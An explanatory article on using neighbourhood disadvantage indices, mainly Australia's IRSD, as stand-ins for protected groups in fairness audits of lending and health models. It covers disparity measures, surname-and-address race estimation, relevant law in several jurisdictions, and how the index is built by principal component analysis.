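# Area-based disadvantage indices as stand-ins for protected groups in algorithmic fairness audits

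## What a fairness audit needs and why auditors turn to places

A fairness audit checks whether a statistical model treats some groups of people worse than others. Lenders use such models to predict who will repay, hospitals to predict whose illness will get worse, and benefits offices to pick out claims that may be fraudulent. The auditor takes people the model has scored, sorts them into groups and compares the groups. Auditors normally sort people by a protected attribute, a personal characteristic, such as race or disability, on which law or policy forbids unfair treatment. Often nobody has recorded the attribute, so some auditors instead sort people by where they live, using a published score of how disadvantaged each neighbourhood is.

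An auditor needs the protected attribute even if the model does not use it. A lender can remove race from a model's inputs, but if the remaining inputs, such as job histories, suburbs and bank balances, differ by race, the model's decisions may too. In their survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the term "fairness under unawareness" for the standard that counts a model as fair if it leaves the attribute out. Meeting this standard does not show that the groups fare equally well, which an auditor can check only by comparing them.

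### Three measures of a gap

Suppose a model predicts each loan applicant's chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 15%. The figures below are invented. They include who would have defaulted if given the money, which no lender knows when it decides.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Average predicted chance of default | 11% | 19% |
| Approved | 85 | 68 |
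| Would have repaid | 90 | 80 |
| Would have repaid, but refused | 9 | 16 |
| Would have defaulted | 10 | 20 |
| Would have defaulted, and refused | 6 | 16 |

The simplest measure is the difference between the two groups' average predictions, here 19% minus 11%, or 8 percentage points. In symbols it is E[f(X) | G = 1] − E[f(X) | G = 0], where f(X) is the model's prediction from a person's recorded features X, and G is 1 for members of the group the auditor is worried about and 0 for everyone else. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) uses this measure for a credit model. The measure needs no cut-off, so it also works for a score that a human official reads before deciding.

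Applicants care more about whether they get the loan. The approval rates are 85% and 68%, a gap of 17 points. This gap depends on the cut-off as well as the model, so a lender could change it a good deal by raising the cut-off from 15% to 20% without changing the model. With more than two groups, Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measures the gap as the highest group's rate of positive predictions minus the lowest group's.

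Neither gap proves that the model is making mistakes. Group B in the table does default more often, so even a very accurate model would give its members higher predictions on average. The auditor therefore compares people with the same true outcome. Among those who would have repaid, the lender refuses 9 of 90 in group A (10%) and 16 of 80 in group B (20%), a gap of 10 points in the error rate. These refused applicants have the strongest complaint, since they would have repaid. Among those who would have defaulted, the lender refuses 6 of 10 in group A (60%) and 16 of 20 in group B (80%), a gap of 20 points. Tomar follows a common convention called equalized odds and reports the larger gap, here 20 points.

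All of these differences are disparities, and they may differ in size. The error rate is the hardest to obtain, because a lender finds out who defaults only among the people it lends to. In the sample of personal-loan applications that Coston and colleagues took from Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 44.9% ended in a funded loan. For the rest, an auditor must either estimate whether the applicant would have defaulted or use only average predictions and approval rates.

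### Why the protected attribute is missing

Every number in the example depends on knowing which hundred people belong to which group. According to Tomar, most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data because they never collected it, people decline to give it, or their records are inconsistent.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a model that flags possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, reports 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024 to 2025, worth £0.8 billion. Amnesty International, in evidence quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, said the department had found bias on characteristics such as age but could not test for race or gender "because of the design of the data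 systems".

In other cases the law restricts collection of the data. Regulation B bars US lenders, with some exceptions, from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). Mortgage lenders and many lenders to small businesses must ask for some of this information. A lender may also ask in order to test its own compliance, but it must tell applicants that they need not answer. For an ordinary car loan or credit card, the rule keeps applicants' race from auditors as well as from loan officers who might discriminate.

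European data protection rules restrict the collection of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin and religious belief, but the law has recently loosened a little. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, allows organisations to process such data "exceptionally", where detecting and correcting bias strictly requires it. They must restrict access to the data, share it with nobody else, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why other data would not have been enough. The permission covers providers of high-risk systems, who already have to look for bias. It also covers other developers and users of AI, but does not require them to look. Under that wording, an organisation may well have to rule out substitutes, presumably including a neighbourhood index, before it uses data on anyone's ethnicity or religion.

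Even where the law requires lenders to ask about race, some applicants don't answer. US mortgage lenders collect race and ethnicity under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, but people who apply online can opt out (Fortune, 2024). Researchers used to assume that applicants who gave no race were more likely to be white. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a US group that studies lending, concluded that this group was probably more diverse than that and removed their records from its calculations. In *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, Meehan and Park (2025) had data on more than 37 million applications and treated "race not provided" as a separate group.

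Both choices are defensible, but neither recovers the missing answers. The problem is worse if people who decline to answer differ from those who do answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of job applicants who withhold their gender in fields dominated by the other gender because they fear discrimination. If such fears are well founded, the auditor's remaining records will tend to omit the people the audit is about.

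Missing data is a less severe problem for socioeconomic position. A lender usually has an applicant's stated income, but seldom knows about their schooling or savings, whether their home is overcrowded, or how many relatives live on the same wage.

### Proxies

A proxy is a recorded variable that an auditor uses in place of one that is not recorded. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, the best-known proxy for race in the United States, combines a person's surname and address. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) sets out the calculation. For each racial group, the auditor takes the share of people with that surname who belong to the group and multiplies it by the share of the whole group that lives in the person's neighbourhood. The auditor then rescales the products to add up to one, which gives a probability for each group. US regulators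 relied on inferred race in a series of car-loan cases beginning with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics asked whether such guesses could support actions with large legal and financial consequences. The debate has since moved to insurance, where Colorado's draft testing rules contemplate the same technique.

That method uses the neighbourhood to improve a guess about an individual. An audit based on a disadvantage index instead groups people by neighbourhood, without guessing about individuals. This appeals to auditors largely because nearly every lender, insurer and hospital already holds addresses, government statisticians publish the scores, and no one has to assign a race to a named customer.

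Convenient proxies can still be inaccurate. Wang and colleagues, who list geographic indicators among the usual proxies, warn that a weak or mistaken link between proxy and attribute can make bias look smaller or larger than it is. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), which estimates fairness from incomplete records, notes that proxy methods often bring "bias and legal concerns" and instead joins the organisation's own data to outside public data.

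### Small areas, regions and their scores

A census office collects answers from households but publishes totals for areas, partly to protect privacy. Smaller areas combine to form larger ones. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) publishes disadvantage scores for areas as small as the Statistical Area Level 1 (SA1). SA1s combine into SA2s, and so on up to SA4s, which Coston and colleagues liken to US counties. In the United States, block groups combine into census tracts, and tracts into counties. Below, "small area" means the smallest unit that has a score, usually home to a few hundred or a few thousand people, and "region" means a larger unit made up of small areas.

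Postcodes fit this scheme badly. Foryciarz, Gladish and colleagues, in *Incorporating area-level social drivers of health in predictive algorithms*, point out that US zip codes were designed for delivering mail, not for grouping similar residents together. This is a practical problem because a postcode is often the only location data an organisation has on file.

A disadvantage index combines several census variables into a single score for each area. The main example here is Australia's Index of Relative Socio-economic Disadvantage (IRSD), one of four indexes in the ABS's Socio-Economic Indexes for Areas (SEIFA). Its 2021 version uses fifteen variables, all signs of disadvantage, including the percentages of people in low-income households, of the labour force out of work, of homes without a car, and of people who do not speak English well. A statistical procedure sets the weight of each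 variable.

According to the ABS's *Socio-Economic Indexes for Areas (SEIFA)* technical paper, a low IRSD score means that a high proportion of an area's residents are relatively disadvantaged. A very high score means that few of them are, but not that the area is rich, because the index does not measure wealth. The scores only rank areas, so an area scoring 500 is not twice as disadvantaged as one scoring 1,000.

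To use an index in an audit, the auditor finds the area that contains each person's address, looks up the area's score, and chooses a cutoff score. People whose areas fall on the disadvantaged side of the cutoff form one area group, and everyone else forms the other. The auditor then compares predictions, approvals or errors between the two area groups, as with groups A and B in the loan example.

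These indices were designed for purposes other than fairness audits. The ABS first produced a relative measure of disadvantage after the 1971 census, and SEIFA in its present form dates from the 1986 census. Governments use it to decide which areas need funding and services, businesses use it to look for opportunities, and researchers use it to study how disadvantage relates to health and other outcomes. Among the American indices, Foryciarz and colleagues trace the social vulnerability index to planning for natural disasters and the social deprivation index to measuring access to health care.

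Health officials later used the vulnerability index to direct COVID-19 tests and vaccines, and the American Heart Association adopted a heart-disease risk score that includes the deprivation index. Besides serving as inputs to predictive models, such indices can be used to check them. Foryciarz and colleagues recommend testing a model separately on people from more and less deprived areas, whether or not the index is among its inputs. Coston and colleagues had already used the IRSD in 2021 to divide loan applicants into those from disadvantaged regions and the rest.

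### The area and the person

All the older uses of disadvantage indices were concerned with areas. A government choosing where to put a clinic needs to know about the place, and it does little harm if some residents are well off. A fairness audit examines how people are treated, so a score that is adequate for siting a clinic may be a poor fit for an audit.

The ABS treats the disadvantage of an area and the disadvantage of a person as separate but related. An area's disadvantage depends mainly on who lives there, but it can also include features of the place, such as poor transport or heavy pollution. SEIFA leaves these features out because the census does not collect data on them. Personal disadvantage depends on a household's own income, education and work. Each kind of disadvantage can affect the other. For example, living somewhere with few services may hold back a person who is otherwise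 comfortable. But a person's circumstances can differ from those of their area, as when a surgeon lives on a poor street or a family in a wealthy suburb is behind on the rent.

An analyst who infers a person's characteristics from the average for that person's area commits the ecological fallacy. The ABS warns that analysts who use its indexes as stand-ins for individual circumstances are likely to misclassify many people. The fallacy can also distort an audit's finding, as a second invented example shows.

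Suppose 100 people apply for loans from a low-scoring area, 40 of them poor, and 100 apply from a high-scoring area, 10 of them poor. One lender refuses 60% of poor applicants and 10% of all others, wherever they live. A second lender ignores personal circumstances and refuses 30% of applicants from the low-scoring area and 15% from the high-scoring one. Both lenders refuse 30 people from the first area and 15 from the second, so an audit by area reports a 15-point gap for each. But the gap between poor applicants and the rest is 50 points at the first lender and 6 at the second. The audit by area is therefore enough for an auditor who wants to know whether lenders refuse more people from some neighbourhoods, but it doesn't show how differently these two lenders treat poor applicants.

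## Deciding which group the index is meant to represent

The two lenders in the last example produced the same 15-point gap between areas, but one treated poor applicants far worse than the other did. Whether the area-based audit succeeded depends on which group the auditor was worried about: people who are poor, people who live in disadvantaged places, or members of a protected group, such as a racial or language minority. An auditor can easily confuse these groups, for instance by measuring a gap between suburbs and reporting it as a gap between rich and poor. The auditor should choose the group before looking up any scores, because that choice determines whether an index is the right tool.

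### People who are poor

For an auditor concerned with personal disadvantage, the index is a proxy, and its quality depends on how closely poor people cluster. In the example they clustered heavily, with 40 of the 50 poor applicants living in the low-scoring area, but 60 of the 100 applicants from that area were not poor. A gap between area groups is therefore only a reason to investigate further. A small gap does not show that the model treats poor applicants fairly, because their results are averaged with those of better-off neighbours. An audit by area also counts the 10 poor applicants in the high-scoring area as advantaged, so it cannot identify them.

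It makes sense to check first what the organisation already knows about households, such as a loan applicant's stated income or an American patient's type of insurance. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 fairness studies of health-care AI, of which six grouped patients by type of insurance, five by income and five by education. Each is an incomplete measure of poverty, but it describes the patient rather than the area where the patient lives.

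### People who live in disadvantaged places

For an auditor concerned with places, the index is the attribute itself, not a proxy for it. Everyone in a low-scoring area belongs to the group by definition, including the surgeon on the poor street. People are misclassified only if their address is wrong or out of date. The second lender's 15-point gap is the disparity this auditor wants to measure.

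Auditors cannot explain such a gap from an index alone, but income data can help. Among applicants who are not poor, the first lender refuses 10% in both areas, while the second refuses 30% in one and 15% in the other. A difference that remains among people with similar incomes suggests that the model penalises the area or something else its residents have in common.

The score also describes only part of what a place is like. SEIFA leaves out transport, so a model that penalised people for long commutes could hurt suburbs that the IRSD does not rank as disadvantaged.

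### Members of a protected group

An index can represent a protected group only to the extent that the group's members live in areas with different scores from everyone else's. Men and women live in the same areas, so the IRSD is almost useless as a stand-in for sex. Racial and language minorities are more concentrated in particular areas, but their presence may barely affect an area's score. For example, the share of residents who speak English poorly has little weight in the IRSD.

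An area's score can be a poor guide to the circumstances of its Indigenous residents. *Area Level Socioeconomic Outcomes for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians* (Biddle and Markham, 2023) reports that Indigenous residents are on average more disadvantaged than non-Indigenous residents in every area of Australia. The differences are largest in remote areas, but some cities and regional towns also have large ones. Indigenous people made up 3.36% of those whose Indigenous status was recorded in the 2021 census, so in most suburbs the IRSD mainly reflects the circumstances of non-Indigenous residents. An audit that used the IRSD would count a struggling Indigenous family in a comfortable suburb as advantaged.

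Biddle and Markham calculate a separate index for 405 areas, using only the circumstances of Indigenous residents. It combines nine measures, including employment, schooling and home ownership. This index is a better guide to where Indigenous people are worst off, but a lender still can't use it to identify which applicants are Indigenous.

When an auditor wants to study race but has only area-level data, an area's racial make-up is a more direct measure than its poverty. In *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025) used racial make-up to study the credit scores of about 500,000 people in North Carolina. They took the racial shares of each ZIP code from both the census and records of mortgage applicants, because the people who apply for credit in a neighbourhood may differ from its residents as a whole.

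Evidence of this kind failed in *Cherry v. Amoco Oil*, a 1980 court case that Sandy and colleagues cite. The plaintiff found that in Atlanta ZIP codes that the company's credit-scoring model rated low, acceptance rates fell as the non-white share of residents rose. The court held that this did not establish even a preliminary case of discrimination.

### What the law protects

Most discrimination law covers neither poverty nor address, though there are exceptions.

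| Jurisdiction | Poverty or social position | Place of residence |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | In part: the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects applicants whose income comes from public assistance | No |
| Great Britain | Not in the Equality Act's list of protected characteristics; public bodies in Scotland and Wales must consider socioeconomic inequality in strategic decisions | No |
| European Union | Not in the anti-discrimination directives; the Charter of Fundamental Rights names "social origin" and "property" | No |
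| Australian federal law | No, except "social origin" in employment | No |
| France | Yes, vulnerability due to a person's economic situation | Yes |
| Quebec | Yes, "social condition" | No |
| District of Columbia | In part: source of income | Yes |

A bank could therefore face a claim in Paris over a gap between suburbs alone. In Sydney, as in most places, the gap matters legally only if it is also evidence about a protected group.

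The EU ban on ethnic discrimination can cover harm to a whole neighbourhood. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), an electricity company had hung its meters about six metres up in a mainly Roma district and at normal height elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that a shopkeeper in the district could rely on the ban even though she was not Roma.

American lawyers use the term "disparate impact" for a neutral rule that harms a protected group more than others. According to Sandy and colleagues, a court asks first whether the rule has that effect, then whether there is a legitimate justification for it, and finally whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Statistical audits mostly address the first question.

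Two federal agencies have recently stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department dropped such claims against the organisations it funds in a rule in the Federal Register (2025). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did the same in July 2026, although it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. The change applies only to Title VI, and other statutes, such as the Fair Housing Act, still recognise disparate impact, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

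Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. One of its regulations, § 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that this term covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software. Hospitals had to comply by May 2025. They must regularly check the tools that use a protected attribute as an input, and make reasonable efforts to reduce any resulting discrimination. They are also responsible for tools they bought from someone else.

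La Cava, Cohen and Aysola argue in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* that the regular checks will miss many biased tools. One widely used program for choosing patients for extra care did not use race, but it was biased because the outcome it predicted was correlated with race. A neighbourhood index is not a protected attribute, so adding one to a tool's inputs would not by itself bring the tool under the duty of regular checks, though the general ban would still apply. A gap between rich and poor areas breaches § 92.210 only if it also reflects discrimination based on one of the six listed traits.

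The regulation remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the Section 1557 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, and § 92.210 is not among them. The Section 1557 regulations were still in the federal code on 13 July 2026 (eCFR, *Title 45*, 2026).

The force of § 92.210 is less certain. La Cava and colleagues expect most lawsuits over such tools to rely on disparate impact, and Section 1557 is enforced through older laws, including Title VI. HHS did not mention § 92.210 when it announced the July change, so it is unclear whether an unintended racial gap would still count as a violation. Courts have allowed individuals to sue under Section 1557, so a private case may settle the question.

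### Why measure places at all

Even where the law does not consider where people live, an audit by area has practical advantages beyond needing no sensitive personal data. Old records usually include addresses, so an auditor can examine decisions that a lender made years before anyone planned an audit. The audit doesn't lose people who skip a demographic question, as some US mortgage applicants do, although it may miss people with no fixed address. The index scores are usually free, and someone else can attach them to the records first so that the people who build or test the model need not see the addresses.

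Area measures can also reveal harms that an audit by race or sex would miss. Tang, London and colleagues (2026) make this their main claim in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, a machine-learning conference position paper. They say fairness researchers have focused on individual traits and neglected "social determinants", the conditions people share because they live in the same place or depend on the same institutions. Mahamadou and colleagues' review supports this description of the field, at least in health care. Of the 73 studies they reviewed, 90% grouped people by demographic traits and 19% by socioeconomic ones.

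Tang and colleagues set three conditions for a social determinant. It must describe a setting rather than a person, social forces must largely explain why it varies between settings, and the setting's boundaries must not be based on the residents' characteristics. School funding per pupil in a ZIP code qualifies, but the ZIP code itself does not, because it is only a label and, unlike school funding, not something a government can improve. The racial make-up of a ZIP code also qualifies, but the racial make-up of a district on the old US "redlining" maps does not, because officials drew those districts partly by race.

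The condition that boundaries be independent of the people inside them is awkward for disadvantage indices. Foryciarz and colleagues criticized ZIP codes for not being designed to group similar residents together, but under this definition that is an advantage. The more carefully a statistical agency draws its small areas around similar households, the harder it is to claim that the boundaries meet the condition.

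Tang and colleagues used 2023 census records for African American women in California to show what an audit by race and sex can miss. They grouped the women by the Area Deprivation Index (ADI), a US index on which a higher score means more deprivation. Median annual income was $38,000 in the areas with low deprivation, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the areas with high deprivation. An audit that compared African American women with everyone else would treat them as one group, even though median income was about twice as high in the least deprived areas as in the most deprived.

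These figures show how varied the group is, but they are weak evidence that place affects income. The ADI is calculated partly from residents' incomes, so we would expect people in high-ADI areas to earn less. People on low wages also move to where rents are low. And the census areas in the analysis each have at least 100,000 residents, far more than a neighbourhood.

A second analysis is more persuasive because the outcome is not part of the index. Tang and colleagues examined about 54,000 breast-screening records from OSF HealthCare, a US hospital system that applies the same screening guideline to all its patients. They compared white women in the least deprived quarter of the ADI scale with white women in the most deprived quarter. The median age at first screening was nearly five years higher in the most deprived quarter. An audit by race and sex would have missed this difference because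 all the women were white. We cannot tell from the records whether poor transport, lack of money or something else caused the delay.

Tang and colleagues also use a mathematical model of college admissions to argue that considering only race can hurt people in poor places. In the model, a college reserves seats for applicants from an under-represented minority. Non-minority applicants from the poor region must compete for the remaining seats with better-prepared applicants from the rich region, and can end up needing a higher score than minority applicants from the rich region. However, the model assumes that race makes no difference to academic preparation within a region. They acknowledge that this leaves out discrimination within a region or a school, so the model cannot show that region matters more than race.

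Tang and colleagues answer two objections, one of which is that a social determinant is technically just another sensitive attribute. They reply that area deprivation is a condition that policy can change, and that it can burden people of every race. But the objection is correct as far as measurement goes. The paper proposes a test called "social determinant parity", which would compare a model's predictions across levels of area deprivation with the same arithmetic used to compare two racial groups. The remedy is different, because if women in some suburbs are screened late, a hospital could run a bus or open a clinic there.

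The other objection is that a causal analysis of race already includes the effects of place, because race influences where people live. Tang and colleagues reply that such an analysis estimates what would happen if a person's race were different, but a policymaker needs to know what would happen if the school or clinic were better. They add that some neighbourhood conditions do not arise from any resident's race or sex. This seems right, but it supports measuring place alongside race, not instead of it.

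Measuring both requires a lot of data. La Cava and colleagues sorted 198,823 emergency admissions at a Boston hospital by sex, race, age and preferred language. They needed at least 175 patients in each group to detect even a difference as large as 20% versus 50% in outcome rates. Only about 65% of the groups defined by all four traits were that big, and only 20% were big enough to detect a difference of 40% versus 50%. Splitting each group again by neighbourhood deprivation would leave a still smaller share big enough.

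### Estimating race from surname and address

An auditor in the United States whose concern is race usually has a better option than a disadvantage index. This is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, described earlier. In symbols, a person with surname s in neighbourhood g belongs to racial group r with probability

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups.

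Here P(r | s) is the surname share and P(g | r) the neighbourhood share.

Suppose, with invented figures and only two groups, that 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white. One neighbourhood has 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.005% of its white residents. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the percentage of that group living in the neighbourhood gives 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006 for Black people and 0.70 × 0.005 = 0.0035 for white people. A person with this surname who lives there therefore has a 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0035) = 63% chance of being Black. In another neighbourhood, with 0.005% of Black residents and 0.015% of white residents, the chance for someone with the same surname is 12.5%.

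The method can go wrong because it assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within a racial group. Lee is a common name among white, Black and Asian Americans. In a suburb whose Asian residents are nearly all Indian, the formula raises the odds that someone named Lee is Asian, although few Indians have that name. The estimate can also be wrong for people who take a spouse's surname. If a surname is common in several groups, the estimate depends mostly on the address, so it shares the weaknesses of an area measure. The method also needs a national table of surnames by race, which the US Census Bureau publishes but many countries do not.

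Assigning each person to their most likely group causes further errors. In the second neighbourhood, everyone with the surname counts as white, including the one in eight who is Black. The people the auditor still labels Black mostly live in heavily Black neighbourhoods, which are often poorer, so the racial gap in loan refusals may look larger than it is. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, cites research that criticises proxy methods for overestimating disparities in this way, and adds that their reported accuracy is often unreliable and varies between groups. There is also an ethical objection, since people have no say in the race a formula assigns them.

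Despite these errors, surname and address together are better evidence of race than a disadvantage score, which was never meant to measure race.

### Whether proxies are lawful in the EU

In Europe, the method raises a legal question before the statistical one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin. Papageorgiou argues that the Court of Justice has read this broadly, so data may count as sensitive if they can reveal ethnicity indirectly. On that reading, an ordinary postcode becomes sensitive once an auditor combines it with a surname to infer someone's ethnicity.

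Some legal scholars worry that almost all data would then be sensitive. They would add conditions, such as requiring that the organisation intend to make the inference, or that the inference be easy or reliable. Papageorgiou thinks that an auditor who estimates ethnicity plainly intends to make the inference, and that the tools are cheap and easy to use, so the main dispute is about reliability. The estimate counts as sensitive data even if it is wrong.

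The auditor therefore needs an exemption to use such proxies, but this does not make them illegal. The EU's AI Act provides the exemption described earlier, but only if the use is strictly necessary. Papageorgiou interprets this as requiring a comparison with the alternatives, based on how much each option intrudes on people, how well it works and whether it is reasonable to expect its use.

Papageorgiou concludes that whether to estimate people's ethnicity or ask them for it depends on the case. Estimation uses more data about each person and gives them no say in the answer, but a stolen list of surnames and postcodes would be harder to misuse than a list of ethnicities. Asking is more accurate, but it costs more and does little for records the organisation already has.

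An audit of disadvantaged places is easier to defend legally, because poverty is not one of the GDPR's special categories and the auditor does not infer anyone's ethnicity. Papageorgiou notes that the legal analysis may differ where someone uses a proxy only as a rough signal of unfairness and never infers the sensitive trait. The defence would be weaker if the auditor chose the index because ethnic minorities live in low-scoring areas and reported the result as a finding about ethnicity. In either case, an address linked to a named customer is personal data, so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply.

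### A procedure for choosing

1. Write one sentence that says who might be harmed and how, such as "the model refuses people because they live in poor suburbs". People who use the system or are subject to it can help. At Stanford Health Care, Mahamadou and colleagues drew on 28 interviews and focus groups with patients, clinicians and developers of three AI tools. They identified eleven groups at risk, most of them defined by social circumstances or illness and not by a legally protected trait.

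2. If the sentence is about a place, use a disadvantage index and report the result as a finding about places. Check whether local law protects residence.

3. If it is about poor people, use household data, such as income or type of insurance, wherever the organisation has them. Use an index if it has none, and do not describe the gap between areas as the gap between poor people and others.

4. If it is about a protected group, find out whether the organisation may ask people directly, even if only a sample of volunteers. If it may not, and the concern is race in the United States, estimate race from surname and address. If that is impossible too, use the racial make-up of each area in preference to its disadvantage score. For sex, an index is of almost no use.

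5. Record the choice before calculating any gap. Otherwise an organisation that finds a large gap between areas can say afterwards that it only ever meant to study race, or the reverse.

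## Building an index from census variables

Two suburbs can have the same IRSD score even if one has many poor households and the other has many people who speak little English. How much each of these counts depends on which census answers the ABS uses and how it weights them. An auditor using the index needs to know both. The weights come from principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to disadvantages that tend to occur in the same places. A disadvantage that tends to occur in different places from the others gets little weight, however badly it affects people.

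### From census answers to percentages

The ABS defines disadvantage broadly, in terms of people's access to resources and their ability to take part in society. It lists the relevant census variables under income, education, employment, occupation, housing and a miscellaneous group that includes disability and family type. For the 2021 IRSD it started with 18 candidate variables, each a percentage of the people, families or homes in an SA1.

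The definitions affect who counts as disadvantaged. The low-income variable is the percentage of people whose household income, adjusted for the number of adults and children, is between $1 and $25,999 a year, which is roughly the bottom fifth. It leaves out households that report no income or a loss, because the ABS found that people in them tended to have fewer other signs of disadvantage. The unemployment variable is a percentage of the labour force, so it leaves out people who have given up looking for work.

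The ABS also leaves out anyone who skipped the relevant question. This doesn't distort an area's score if those people resemble their neighbours who answered, but if poorer residents skip the income question more often, the area looks better off than it is.

Some variables make sense only as descriptions of areas. A trade certificate helps the person who holds it, but the ABS treats certificates as a sign of disadvantage because areas with many of them also tend to have many people in lower-skilled jobs. The ABS also treats having no car as a sign of disadvantage, though it acknowledges that people need cars less where public transport is good.

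Housing costs are harder to capture. The IRSD counts homes rented for less than $250 a week as a sign of disadvantage, so a poor family paying $500 a week for a flat near the city centre adds nothing to this variable. The ABS tried adding a measure of housing stress, meaning lower-income households that spend at least 30% of their income on housing. It found that this had little effect on the overall distribution of scores and noted that the definition had limitations.

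The 2021 census asked about long-term health conditions for the first time, but the ABS left the answers out of the index because researchers who use SEIFA to study health could not easily interpret their results if poor health were part of the definition of disadvantage. Leaving them out also helps an auditor testing a hospital's model. The IRSD still partly reflects health, however, because it includes the percentage of people under 70 who need help with everyday activities because of disability, illness or old age.

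The ABS next standardises each variable so that those with the widest ranges don't dominate the index. It subtracts the average across areas and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the areas vary. Suppose, with invented figures, that in an average area 20% of people live in low-income households and 3% speak English poorly, with standard deviations of 10 and 6 percentage points. An area with 30% of people in low-income households would get a standardised value of 1 for income, and an area where 9% speak English poorly would get a 1 for language.

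### Areas without a score

Percentages are unreliable where few people live. In an area with five workers, one person's occupation can change the share of labourers by 20 percentage points. The ABS therefore gives no score to an SA1 with ten or fewer residents, fewer than six employed people, or fewer than six homes it can classify. It also excludes areas where 20% or fewer of the residents live in private homes, which presumably rules out most areas that are mainly a prison, a barracks or a nursing home.

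These rules removed 2,412 SA1s in 2021, of which 1,357 had no residents. A later check removed another 150 from the IRSD because at least one of the index's variables had a denominator below six, such as fewer than six families with young children. Some people in an audit will live in areas without a score, and the auditor should report how many. If they live in institutions or very remote places, leaving them out may remove some of the people the audit is about.

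The ABS also alters its published counts slightly to protect privacy. An altered numerator can be larger than its denominator, so the ABS adjusts any share that would fall below 0% or above 100%.

### Principal component analysis

After removing the unreliable areas, the ABS calculates the correlation between every pair of variables. A correlation is 1 if two variables rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. If an area is missing a value for one variable, the ABS still uses that area for pairs that don't include that variable.

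Suppose, as an invented example, that an index has only three standardised variables: low income, unemployment and poor English. Low income and unemployment tend to be high in the same areas, with a correlation of 0.7. Poor English has a correlation of only 0.2 with each of them.

An index multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread out the areas' scores as much as possible, so that one number preserves as much as it can of the differences between areas. It measures the spread by the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise doubling every weight would increase the variance.

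| Weight on low income | Weight on unemployment | Weight on poor English | Variance of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.70 |
| 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.80 |

To get the variance, take 1 and add, for each pair of variables, twice the product of their two weights and their correlation. For the last row, using exact weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, that is

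1 + 2 × (2/3 × 2/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 1/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 × 1/3 × 0.2) = 1.8.

No other weights give a larger variance, so this weighted sum is the first principal component. Its variance, 1.8, is called its eigenvalue. Each of the three standardised variables has a variance of 1, so their total variance is 3, and the first component explains 1.8 / 3 = 60% of it.

Poor English gets half the weight of the other two variables only because it is less correlated with them. If it were uncorrelated with them, its weight would be zero, however much harm it did.

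The analysis produces further components, each uncorrelated with those before it. In this example the second component is almost entirely poor English, with a weight of 0.94, and explains another 30% of the variance. But the ABS builds the IRSD from the first component alone, and an index built this way would leave out most of the information about where people speak little English.

A variable's loading is its correlation with the component. It equals the variable's weight multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue, and that square root is 1.34 here. Low income and unemployment each have a loading of 0.89, and poor English has a loading of 0.45.

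### Removing variables

The ABS uses two rules to shorten its list. The first, applied before the analysis, is generally to drop one of any two variables that measure similar things and have a correlation above 0.8 or below −0.8, so that the index doesn't count the same thing twice. No pair of IRSD candidates was that closely related in 2021. In the companion Index of Relative Socio-economic Advantage and Disadvantage (IRSAD), which also includes signs of advantage, the share of people with degrees had a correlation of 0.88 with the share in professional jobs, so the ABS dropped the degree variable.

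The ABS then drops variables with loadings between −0.3 and 0.3, one at a time starting with the weakest, and repeats the analysis without them. Three candidates for the 2021 IRSD had loadings in this range: low-skilled sales jobs (−0.27), trade certificates (−0.21) and homes with one bedroom or none (−0.01). The 0.3 limit is a convention among statisticians. In the invented example, if poor English had a correlation of 0.1 instead of 0.2 with each of the other variables, its loading would fall to 0.25, below the limit.

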